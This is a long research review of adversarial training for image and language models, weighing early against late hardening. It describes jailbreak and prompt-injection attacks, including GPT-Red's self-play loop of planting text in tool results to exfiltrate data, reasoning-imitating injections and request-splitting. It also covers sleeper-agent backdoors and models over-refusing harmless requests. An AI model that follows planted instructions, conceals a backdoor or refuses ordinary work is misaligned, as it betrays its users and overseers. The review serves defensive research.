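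*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, January 2025) trained a new CLIP image encoder on DataComp-1B with attacks from the first step. The method is similar to that of AdvXL, which Zeyu Wang also led. The team raised the picture size from 112 to 336 pixels and the number of attack steps from two to four. The text encoder had ordinary training beforehand and stayed frozen. The resulting model is called ΔCLIP. In the table, the attack may change each pixel by at most 4, and Stanford Cars is a set of photographs of car models.

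| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Stanford Cars, clean | Stanford Cars, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 79.4 | 0 |
| FARE (late) | 70.8 | 35.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| TeCoA (late) | 74.9 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| ΔCLIP (early) | 74.8 | 60.0 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

ΔCLIP beat the late methods by at least 17.5 points on ImageNet, even though only they had trained on ImageNet pictures. The gap was very large on cars. But on satellite pictures, ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack, below FARE's 11.1%.

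These models differ in more than when adversarial training began. ΔCLIP has about twice as many parameters in its image encoder, takes larger images and learned from far more of them. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that the late methods overfitted to ImageNet, and the results on cars support this. If so, the problem may be the narrow data and short training, which a developer could correct without starting over. A fair comparison would use an ordinary CLIP of the same size, adversarially fine-tuned on hundreds of millions of web images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also found that adversarial fine-tuning damages CLIP's general abilities, and proposes a defence that alters suspicious images when the model is in use.

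One experiment in *Double Visual Defense* bears more directly on timing. The team built versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and attacked them during instruction tuning, the late stage in which the model learns to answer questions. The attacks altered the picture to make the model mispredict the next word of the answer. With ΔCLIP as the image encoder, this second round of adversarial training raised accuracy on a question-answering test from 41.1% to 52.4% under an attack twice as large as the one in the table. With ordinary CLIP, training collapsed. The team took this as a sign that late adversarial training depends on earlier adversarial training, but later results from Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that gradually increasing the attack's strength might have prevented the collapse.

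Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, put encoders from AdvXL into the same vision-language model and tested them against image-based jailbreaks. In one test, the attacker could change pixels by up to 128, half the full range, to make the model write toxic text. Out of 1,200 prompts, the model gave 503 toxic answers with ordinary CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with the largest AdvXL encoder. The advantage was smaller against an attack named HADES, which puts the harmful words into the picture as readable text and adds a harmful image. HADES succeeded 62.4% of the time against ordinary CLIP, 55.9% against FARE and 48.1% against the largest AdvXL encoder. It doesn't need small changes to pixels, so training against them protects less.

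Malik and colleagues also found that a robust encoder can't protect a system that uses a weak one as well. When they added ordinary CLIP to the AdvXL encoder, the score for captions of attacked pictures fell from 93.2 to 18.1. Vision-language models always take the user's text as input too, and neither team hardened them against attacks through that text.

### What carries over to text

Some of these lessons are about training in general, so they may also hold for language models. Ordinary fine-tuning can erase robustness, so a developer who used adversarial training in pre-training might have to continue it in post-training. AdvXL suggests that the attacks used early in training could be weak and need little compute. Any claim that adversarial pre-training helps needs a comparison with ordinary pre-training followed by the same late adversarial training.

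The definition of success is harder to transfer to language models. A photograph of a frog has a correct label, and the attacker may change each pixel only within a set limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent of either. A harmful answer has no formal definition, so no loss function can express one exactly. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, which can be wrong or be successfully attacked itself.

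The limit on changes to the input disappears for language models for a related reason. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer, so researchers require the altered picture to look like the original. But working instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so every possible prompt counts as an allowed attack. The set 𝒮 in the min-max formula then has no useful boundary, and robustness within a small part of it is little evidence of robustness in the rest.

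Even with a limit on how much an attack could change the text, attacks would be harder to find than they are for images. Following the gradient found worse cases on images than people could, but Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still found stronger jailbreaks for language models than algorithms did. AdvXL's first stage used little compute because one or two gradient steps were enough to find a damaging change to an image, and they aren't enough for real text. Embedding-space attacks can use the gradient and a size limit, but only by allowing inputs that nobody could type.

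Prompt injection is closer to the image problem in that success is easy to measure, since whether an assistant sent an email to a stranger is a matter of fact. But the attacker can still use any text. Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that jailbreaks might be easier to defend against than image attacks, because a chat model could simply never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "cat" for some pictures and not for others. They reply that an attacker can split the request into questions that each look harmless.

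The image models were trained and tested against the same kind of attack, altered pixels. In language model pre-training, an attack can raise the loss on the true next token, but that loss doesn't measure harm. A model trained against such attacks would learn to keep predicting text well, but it would later have to resist people who want it to write something fluent and dangerous.

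## Chat models are hardened at the end of training, 2023 to 2026

Adversarial training of chat models began as a step after pre-training, largely because of cost. In September 2023, soon after GCG was published, Jain and colleagues considered attacking a language model during pre-training and judged that this "may be infeasible in many cases". Pre-training is already very expensive, and crafting a single GCG attack could take hours on several processors.

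They also saw that most training examples contain no harmful request for an attacker to exploit. For example, if someone adds a jailbreak to a request for a cake recipe, the model should still give the recipe.

### Human-written attacks in instruction tuning

Jain and colleagues instead used instruction tuning, training LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a standard set of mostly harmless examples. 20% of the time, they replaced an example with a harmful prompt from Anthropic's collection of human-written attacks, paired with a refusal. They acknowledged that using these ready-made prompts only approximated adversarial training.

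Including harmful prompts in the training had almost no effect. With a GCG suffix attached, harmful requests succeeded 96% of the time with or without those prompts. The team also gave an instruction-tuned model 500 more training steps with harmful prompts mixed in, after which the success rate with a suffix was 95%. Even without a suffix, that model complied with 89% of harmful requests. It had hardly learned to refuse, so the experiment is weak evidence about hardening a model that already refuses harmful requests.

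The team also tried training the model directly against the harmful answers in the collection, but the model then repeated the same token in reply to almost every prompt.

Defences outside the model did better. When ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before it reached Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, but performance on ordinary requests dropped by about 10%. A filter that blocked improbable text caught almost all the GCG suffixes, but also nearly one in ten ordinary prompts.

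### Attacks inside the training loop

In early 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues describe as the first adversarial training algorithm to make language models more robust against a variety of attacks. R2D2 generates GCG suffixes while the model trains, and refreshes them only once every several steps to save computation. Its loss has one part for harmful requests and one for ordinary requests:

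$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the first part, x is a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer. The attack δ makes ŷ as probable as it can. If x asks for a phishing email, training raises the probability, under attack, of "Sorry, I can't do that" and lowers the probability of the email. The second part uses a separate set of harmless requests, 𝒟ᵤ, with helpful answers and no attack. Mazeika and colleagues found this part necessary because the model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

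Xhonneux and colleagues kept this two-part loss in their method, CAT, but replaced the GCG suffixes with embedding-space attacks, which take 20 passes through the model each, compared with 2,570 for an R2D2 attack. They also added cut-offs to stop training from pushing too hard towards the refusal or away from the harmful answer.

CAT made models more robust than R2D2 did, and it took less compute. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the same kind of model trained with CAT. PAIR still succeeded often against two other models trained with CAT. The team also ran a control that many studies lack. They used CAPO, a variant of CAT that doesn't need the harmless requests, to fine-tune a small model with and without attacks. Robustness did not improve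 without the attacks, so the gain came from them.

These models learned to refuse requests partly based on their style. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" while answering some harmful requests that were worded more politely. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same pattern in their models, although these refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

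Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack deeper into the network in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Latent adversarial training shifts the vectors that a network computes between its input and output, here at four layers spread through the model. These vectors represent more abstract features than token embeddings do, and the team hoped that attacking them would help remove whatever produces a harmful answer, regardless of how the prompt is worded. They were responding partly to evidence that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially.

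For Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with attacks on the embeddings and deeper layers. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training without attacks accounted for most of the improvement against GCG, cutting its rate to 3.9%, but PAIR's rate rose to 14.3%. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The researchers could still jailbreak their Llama 3 models by hand.

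### Adaptive attackers

Researchers had tested most defences with collections of old attacks or with general-purpose algorithms. In October 2025, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks that were fitted to the defence and used much more computation. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had originally been published with reported attack success rates near zero.

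An adaptive attack of this kind is a loop in which the attacker proposes prompts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues automated the loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning and with a search in which a language model suggested the revisions. They also ran an online competition with over 500 human attackers.

Three of the twelve defences had trained the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against two of them, Circuit Breakers (a defence against jailbreaks) and StruQ (against prompt injection). The third, Meta SecAlign, had let through only 2% of a standard set of prompt injections, but 96% got through when Nasr and colleagues searched for new ones.

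They put these failures down to training on a fixed set of attacks. In image recognition, they argue, only methods that search for new attacks inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness, and even then only against the kinds of attack the search covers. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training do search inside the loop, but none was among the twelve defences, so this study doesn't show that they fail. It isn't reassuring about them either, because one of the broken defences, a prompt-injection detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a min-max objective.

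The human competitors still did better than the automated search. On a selected group of defences and tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

### Giving the hardest attacks more weight

Researchers have continued to refine the embedding-space methods. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that CAT and its relatives minimise an average. A model can have a low average loss while a few attacks still work very well. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss on attacked examples with an objective whose main term is

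$$s\,\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\mathcal{L}/s)\big]$$

ℒ is the loss on one attacked example, and s is a number that the main versions adjust during training. The exponential gives more weight to examples with a high loss. If s is 1, an example with a loss of 3 has about seven times as much influence on the weights as an example with a loss of 1. If s is very large, the formula becomes the ordinary average.

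Adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the attack success rate on Mistral-7B, averaged over four types of test, from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one version added to CAT reached 0%, but the model scored only 65% on 40 simple harmless requests. The robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues have therefore improved on CAT by the standards of 2024, but they have not run the kind of test that broke the twelve earlier defences.

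### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger effort, built around a model it trained to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem as Nasr and colleagues, that training on a limited collection of attacks leaves a model vulnerable to new ones. Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. Its main subject was prompt injection. One round of training for this task goes as follows:

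1. Choose a defender from a varied group of models, and give it a task that uses tools, such as finding a document in a company's files.
2. Choose a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, for example one search result, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. Let GPT-Red write an attack, try it on the defender, look at the response and revise the attack. It submits one final version.
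4. Check that the attack stays within the rules. GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that would require access a real outsider doesn't have.
5. Put the final attack in the chosen place and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal, and reward the defender if it ignored the attack and finished the user's task.
7. Update both models.

The defender can't earn its reward by refusing to do anything, because it also has to complete the task. This requirement serves the same purpose as the part of the R2D2 loss that covers ordinary requests. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Using a varied group of defenders forced it to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

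In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against attackers that did not learn. Self-play produced the most robust defenders and improved them fastest. For the full run, the team started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition. Human testers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also got a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

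OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had contributed to previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

GPT-5.6 became much harder to attack. Some injections imitate the model's reasoning so that it treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a difficult set of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than through a web page or file. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

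These figures need some care because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests. It could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6 during testing, which made the test harder than replaying old attacks, and it succeeded less than 4% of the time in the scenarios from the public competition. But this result does not show how often a different attacker of equal strength would succeed.

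Wallace and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping some material out of training, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and every task involving coding agents. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although errors in the labels and scoring meant that no model could score 100% on some of them. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, but those were written against earlier models.

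The evidence is thinner for jailbreaks. GPT-Red trained on them, and its reward rose as the defender's answer came closer to a fully harmful one. However, Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages and attacks through images than on its main task.

Wallace and colleagues devote one sentence of their literature review to methods that resemble adversarial pre-training. They write that early adversarial training concerned "small-scale image classification using pretraining like methods", whereas developers now make language models safe with example answers and reinforcement learning. This fairly describes the work of Mądry and colleagues, but it leaves out later and much larger image models such as AdvXL. Wallace and colleagues don't argue that the earlier approach would fail for language models. Their own design would be hard to move into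 pre-training because it needs a defender that can already use tools and follow a user's instructions.

### How well do whole systems hold up?

Besides training the model to resist attacks, developers of chat services usually screen what users send and what the model writes, and some monitor its reasoning or internal activity. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested such systems for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, by sending attacks through the developers' paid interfaces.

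Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

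The table gives results for four leading systems in July 2026. The costs come from the random attacks and assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
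| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A system with a zero in the table may still have complied with some requests, since an attack that worked on, for example, a third of the requests in a field would not be counted. The automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked.

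Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. These attacks broke the twelve defences in 2025. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI acknowledges the limit and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The results also can't show how much adversarial training contributed. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, such as the classifiers that Anthropic introduced alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A filter may have stopped an attack that would have worked on the model alone. GPT-5.6's clean result is particularly weak evidence about GPT-Red, because the leaderboard tested jailbreaks and GPT-Red trained mainly on prompt injections.

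The same generation of models did less well in tests with adaptive attacks, which keep adjusting to the model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models, including Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

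Such attacks now take longer, at least against some systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, December 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every leading system it had tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Developers now also run long searches for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after the model's release.

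## The case for starting earlier, and the case against

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 much harder to attack by using GPT-Red in reinforcement learning, after pre-training. Anyone who wants adversarial training to start earlier therefore has to show that late training leaves a weakness and that attacking the model sooner would remove it.

### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals are rare, and most are a sentence or two at the end of a paper on something else. Liu and colleagues tried adversarial pre-training on encoders and ended their 2020 paper by calling for faster methods, trials in other domains, and more research on how this training affects generalisation and robustness.

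Later suggestions concern chat models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) recommends adding adversarial inputs to the training data, then continuing to train the pre-trained model on new ones from people or algorithms. This would be adversarial training in the strict sense only if the algorithm attacked the current model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, leaves open whether some mechanism in pre-training could prevent the behaviour from arising. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that fine-tuning often fails to make a model robustly safe, and that researchers should look for ways to change pre-training itself. Either data filtering or adversarial training would be such a change.

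*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* makes the plainest proposal, suggesting adversarial training during pre-training to deal with vulnerabilities early. The passage doesn't specify an attack or explain how to fit one into next-token prediction.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives an economic reason for starting earlier. Developers normally have to repeat adversarial training for every new task. If a developer did it once, during pre-training, everyone who adapts the model would inherit its robustness, and the developer could recover the expense by licensing the model.

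### Is late safety training too shallow?

Much of the case for starting earlier rests on evidence that post-training changes a model only superficially. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 findings by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. The first is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model may have learned to begin with "I can't help with that" but changed little in how it would continue after "Sure, here is how", so an attacker only has to get it past the opening. The second is that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, even when nobody intends it.

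Ji and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuned models return to their pre-training behaviour. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the evidence from that study suggests that the influence of pre-training grows with model size and the amount of data. If so, late safety training could become less effective as models grow.

Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, made a similar argument in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that nobody would ignore a child's upbringing until the age of twelve and then try to get the last six years right. In his account, a model learns most of its representations of values in pre-training, and post-training mainly moves it between personas it already has. He added that this is changing, because post-training now takes up a growing share of training and alters models more than it used to. Gleave was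 arguing for filtering the pre-training data and adding material about good behaviour, so his comparison gives a reason to care about pre-training but no reason to prefer adversarial attacks to better text.

The best reply is that shallow training can be made deeper without starting again. Qi and colleagues themselves proposed changes to the fine-tuning data and objective. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to a training signal that weakens towards the end of an answer, so the model never finishes learning the safe behaviour there. They found the undertrained parts by looking for tokens that the original model still rated as more probable than the safety-trained model did. Training those parts further cut attack success rates by 48 to 98% on Llama and Qwen models while preserving general ability.

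Researchers could investigate this dispute by giving one model adversarial pre-training and another a deeper form of late training, with the same total computation, and then fine-tuning both on harmless data to see which keeps its refusals. They should also include a third model whose pre-training text contains ordinary refusals but no attacks. Otherwise, an advantage over late training might come from seeing refusals early rather than from the attacks.

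### Does robustness need more data?

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a classifier that resists attacks can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one, even for a simple kind of data and whatever the training method. Pre-training uses by far the most data of any training stage, often trillions of tokens, whereas many of the late-stage defences used a few thousand harmful requests or fewer.

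Results from image models partly support the argument. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) cites several studies in which more unlabelled pre-training data made image models more robust, and AdvXL improved greatly when it trained on web images as well as ImageNet. But adding text does not by itself add attacks. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* points out that people create adversarial inputs deliberately and that these don't occur naturally, so a model may never see the full range of them in training. An attack can turn any passage into an adversarial example, but only for that attack's goal. Training on a trillion passages altered to make the next word harder to predict may teach a model little about refusing a disguised request.

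Late training can also produce its own data, since GPT-Red writes new attacks for as long as OpenAI runs it. And the shortage of data may matter less for large models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which Gleave co-wrote, reports that larger models are not consistently more robust without safety training, but that they need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. The data argument therefore depends on whether models can learn something from attacks on raw text that they can't learn from fewer, well-aimed late attacks.

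### Do fragile features form in pre-training?

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This appears to be necessary in language models. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens, so the tokens can't all have directions at right angles to each other.

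Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads for feature j as

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

h is the vector of activations, vⱼ the direction of feature j and aⱼ its true strength. The sum is the interference from the other features. It's usually small, because few features are active at once. But suppose that a hundred unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.1 adds 0.5 to the network's reading for "dog", although the picture contains no dog.

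*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attacks in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When features appeared less often in the data, the networks used more superposition, and attacks generally did more damage. Adversarial training reduced both the superposition and the damage. In one comparison, interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, versions trained against larger attacks had activations that were easier to break down into separate features. This suggests less superposition, though Gorton and Lewis could not measure it directly. Their main results on the small networks come from a one-step attack, which is a weak test of robustness.

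Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging attack on a small network. PGD found almost the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about zero for random changes. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first suggested the link but was tentative about how much it matters in practice.

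Elimadi (2026) found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarially trained toy networks have less superposition because they represent fewer features. In an artificial data set with some features designed to be fragile, the networks dropped exactly those features. However, Elimadi also cites Bereska and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial training could increase the number of features.

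This supports early training only if a model forms its features in pre-training and later training can't easily rearrange them. These experiments used toy networks and image classifiers, and they compared networks with and without adversarial training, not early with late training. Elimadi's work on GPT-2 Small counts against the assumption that features are hard to rearrange later, since adversarial training changed the internal features of a model that had already finished ordinary pre-training. Starting earlier might change them more thoroughly or with less compute. An experiment could test this by measuring superposition after attacks at different stages of training.

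### Can late training hide a fault?

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied language models deliberately trained to behave badly only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise the cue more precisely, so that they behaved well in tests but kept the fault. The argument for starting earlier is that attacks during pre-training might stop such a fault from forming, while later attacks risk teaching the model to hide it.

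Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) saw a related effect in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model to answer each of eight keywords with a particular nonsense phrase, then fine-tuned it further on clean text while attacking its embeddings or deeper layers. With some settings, the planted responses became more entrenched. But the same thing happened when they used random noise instead of attacks, so adversarial training wasn't the only possible cause.

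This is the weakest argument for starting early. An attack during pre-training would also have to find the cue, and if it missed, it might entrench the fault in the same way. Some faults arise only in post-training. Both experiments planted the fault first and trained against it afterwards, so neither shows what would happen if the attacks were present from the start.

### What would an early attack aim at?

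The most basic objection is that raw text doesn't define a successful attack. R2D2 and CAT had data that identified harmful answers and refusals, but a web page about chemistry provides only the next word to predict. Early in pre-training, a model also has no refusals to break, and it predicts poorly even without an attack. Sam and colleagues mention the worry that introducing safety training too early could hold a model back before it has learned basic linguistic structure.

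A developer could avoid the last problem by starting the attacks later in pre-training. For example, Liu and colleagues attacked BERT only in the second half of its pre-training. Or the developer could introduce refusals earlier. Sam and colleagues turned some of the most harmful passages in their corpus into requests paired with refusals, and trained the model to predict them as ordinary text. Their safety pre-training didn't include training against attacks, but the same pairs would give an attack a clear target. The method would then be much like CAT, but earlier and mixed with far more ordinary text.

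Another possibility is to use text with a known correct answer, such as worked sums or questions about a passage. An attacker could insert misleading material, and the model would have to give the right answer anyway. This approach wouldn't require a definition of harm, and the attack resembles prompt injection more than a jailbreak.

So the objection rules out the idea that attacks on next-word prediction would by themselves teach a model what to refuse, but it doesn't rule out adversarial pre-training with selected material. Stability on ordinary text might also make later refusal training more effective. Experiments would have to test this, and there is reason for doubt because ALUM's smoothness term failed to stop word-swapping attacks on BERT.

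### New attacks and later training

Late training is easier to update than pre-training, which a developer can't rerun whenever someone invents a new jailbreak. OpenAI trained progressively stronger attackers over about six months and used them on successive models. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the injections that imitate a model's own reasoning. This attack makes sense only against a model that has learned to reason in a recognisable format, which a half-trained model that only continues text has not.

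Early training would therefore have to give general protection rather than immunity to a list of known tricks. There is some evidence that adversarial training can generalise this way, since training chat models against CAT's embedding attacks also protected them against attacks in real text. A developer who hardens a model early can also still update it late. ALUM improved a little further when adversarial fine-tuning followed adversarial pre-training. The objection is therefore strong against replacing late training, but much weaker against adding an earlier stage.

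Later training may also undo the gain in robustness, as ordinary fine-tuning did in Chen and colleagues' image networks. Image networks kept more of their robustness when fine-tuning was brief and included attacks, but language models go through several stages of post-training, including a lot of reinforcement learning.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument from shallowness, which implies that robustness from pre-training should survive post-training because post-training barely changes what a model learned earlier. If post-training can wipe out that robustness, starting early gives less protection. Both may be partly true, because fine-tuning may leave a model's knowledge in place while changing how it behaves under attack. Supporters of early adversarial training need evidence that robustness lasts through post-training as well as knowledge does.

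One way around the problem is in-context learning, in which a language model learns a new task from examples in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erase what the model learned in pre-training. Kumano proved that a simplified transformer, adversarially pre-trained on many classification tasks, can handle attacked inputs in a new task after seeing only clean examples of it. The gap between its error and the lowest error any classifier could achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. A model with ordinary pre-training can't reach that lowest error even with unlimited data.

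The proof assumes a simplified, linear form of attention, artificial data and an attacker with a limited budget. It also compares adversarial pre-training only with ordinary pre-training. An ordinary model given a short adversarial stage at the end, on the same mixture of tasks, might do just as well.

### Does resistance to attacks cost ability?

Adversarial training usually lowers the accuracy of image classifiers on ordinary pictures, and *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022) lists this trade-off among the open problems of adversarial pre-training. In Kumano's setting it is possible to see exactly where the loss comes from. Each input is a list of measurements. They average μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the matrix Σ describes how much they vary. The best weights for adding them up are

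$$w_{\text{ordinary}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu,\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the size of the attack. When the measurements are independent, the ordinary classifier divides each average by its variance, and the robust one divides it by the variance plus τ.

Suppose that measurement A averages 1 with a variance of 1, and measurement B averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. B's signal is small but varies little, so the ordinary classifier gives it ten times as much weight as A and gets 92% of clean inputs right. An attacker who can move the input by a total distance of 0.51 can reverse B, and accuracy falls to about 1%. For an attack of that size, τ is 1, and the best robust classifier gives A five times as much weight as B. It gets 69% right under attack, but only 85% on clean inputs because it makes little use of B.

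More data doesn't remove this loss. Gorton and Lewis suggest a similar explanation for larger networks: if superposition lets a model represent more features, then reducing superposition also reduces the model's capacity. A general-purpose language model could then lose some of the faint but useful patterns that pre-training is meant to find.

Millière (2023) makes a broader version of the objection in *The Alignment Problem in Context*. He argues that language models are vulnerable because they learn so readily from whatever is in the prompt, which is also what makes them useful. On this view, no method could remove the weakness without severely damaging the model's abilities, so the timing of adversarial training would hardly matter.

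The results so far are mixed. ALUM raised BERT's scores on ordinary language tests, and OpenAI reported no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6. But adversarial training of GPT-2 Small weakened one of the skills Elimadi tested, though it preserved another. Good results on a few tests can't rule out a loss elsewhere, so answering the objection requires broad testing of models large enough to have abilities whose loss would matter.

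### Early and late training compared directly

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) describe a small experiment that bears on both Millière's argument and the question of timing. They trained transformers with GPT-2's architecture to infer the weights of a weighted sum from 40 examples in a prompt, then calculate the sum for a new list of numbers. Each example gave a list of 20 numbers and the result. An attacker could alter some of the examples to make the model give a particular wrong result, much as a prompt injection makes an assistant do what an outsider wants.

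Ordinary training gave little protection. By altering the list of numbers in a single example, an attacker could bring the model's answer very close to the chosen one. Anwar and colleagues then compared two remedies for an eight-layer model:

- **Early:** 500,000 training steps from scratch, with attacks throughout.
- **Late:** 500,000 ordinary steps, followed by 100,000 steps with attacks.

Each attack took five gradient steps against the current model. Both methods made the models considerably more robust, by similar amounts. Anwar and colleagues concluded that adversarial pre-training added little benefit for its extra computation. Training against attacks on three examples also helped against attacks on seven.

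The models could still learn from the prompt. Accuracy without an attack fell only slightly when training used altered lists, and moderately when it used altered results. This is some evidence against Millière's view, at least for a task with one correct answer.

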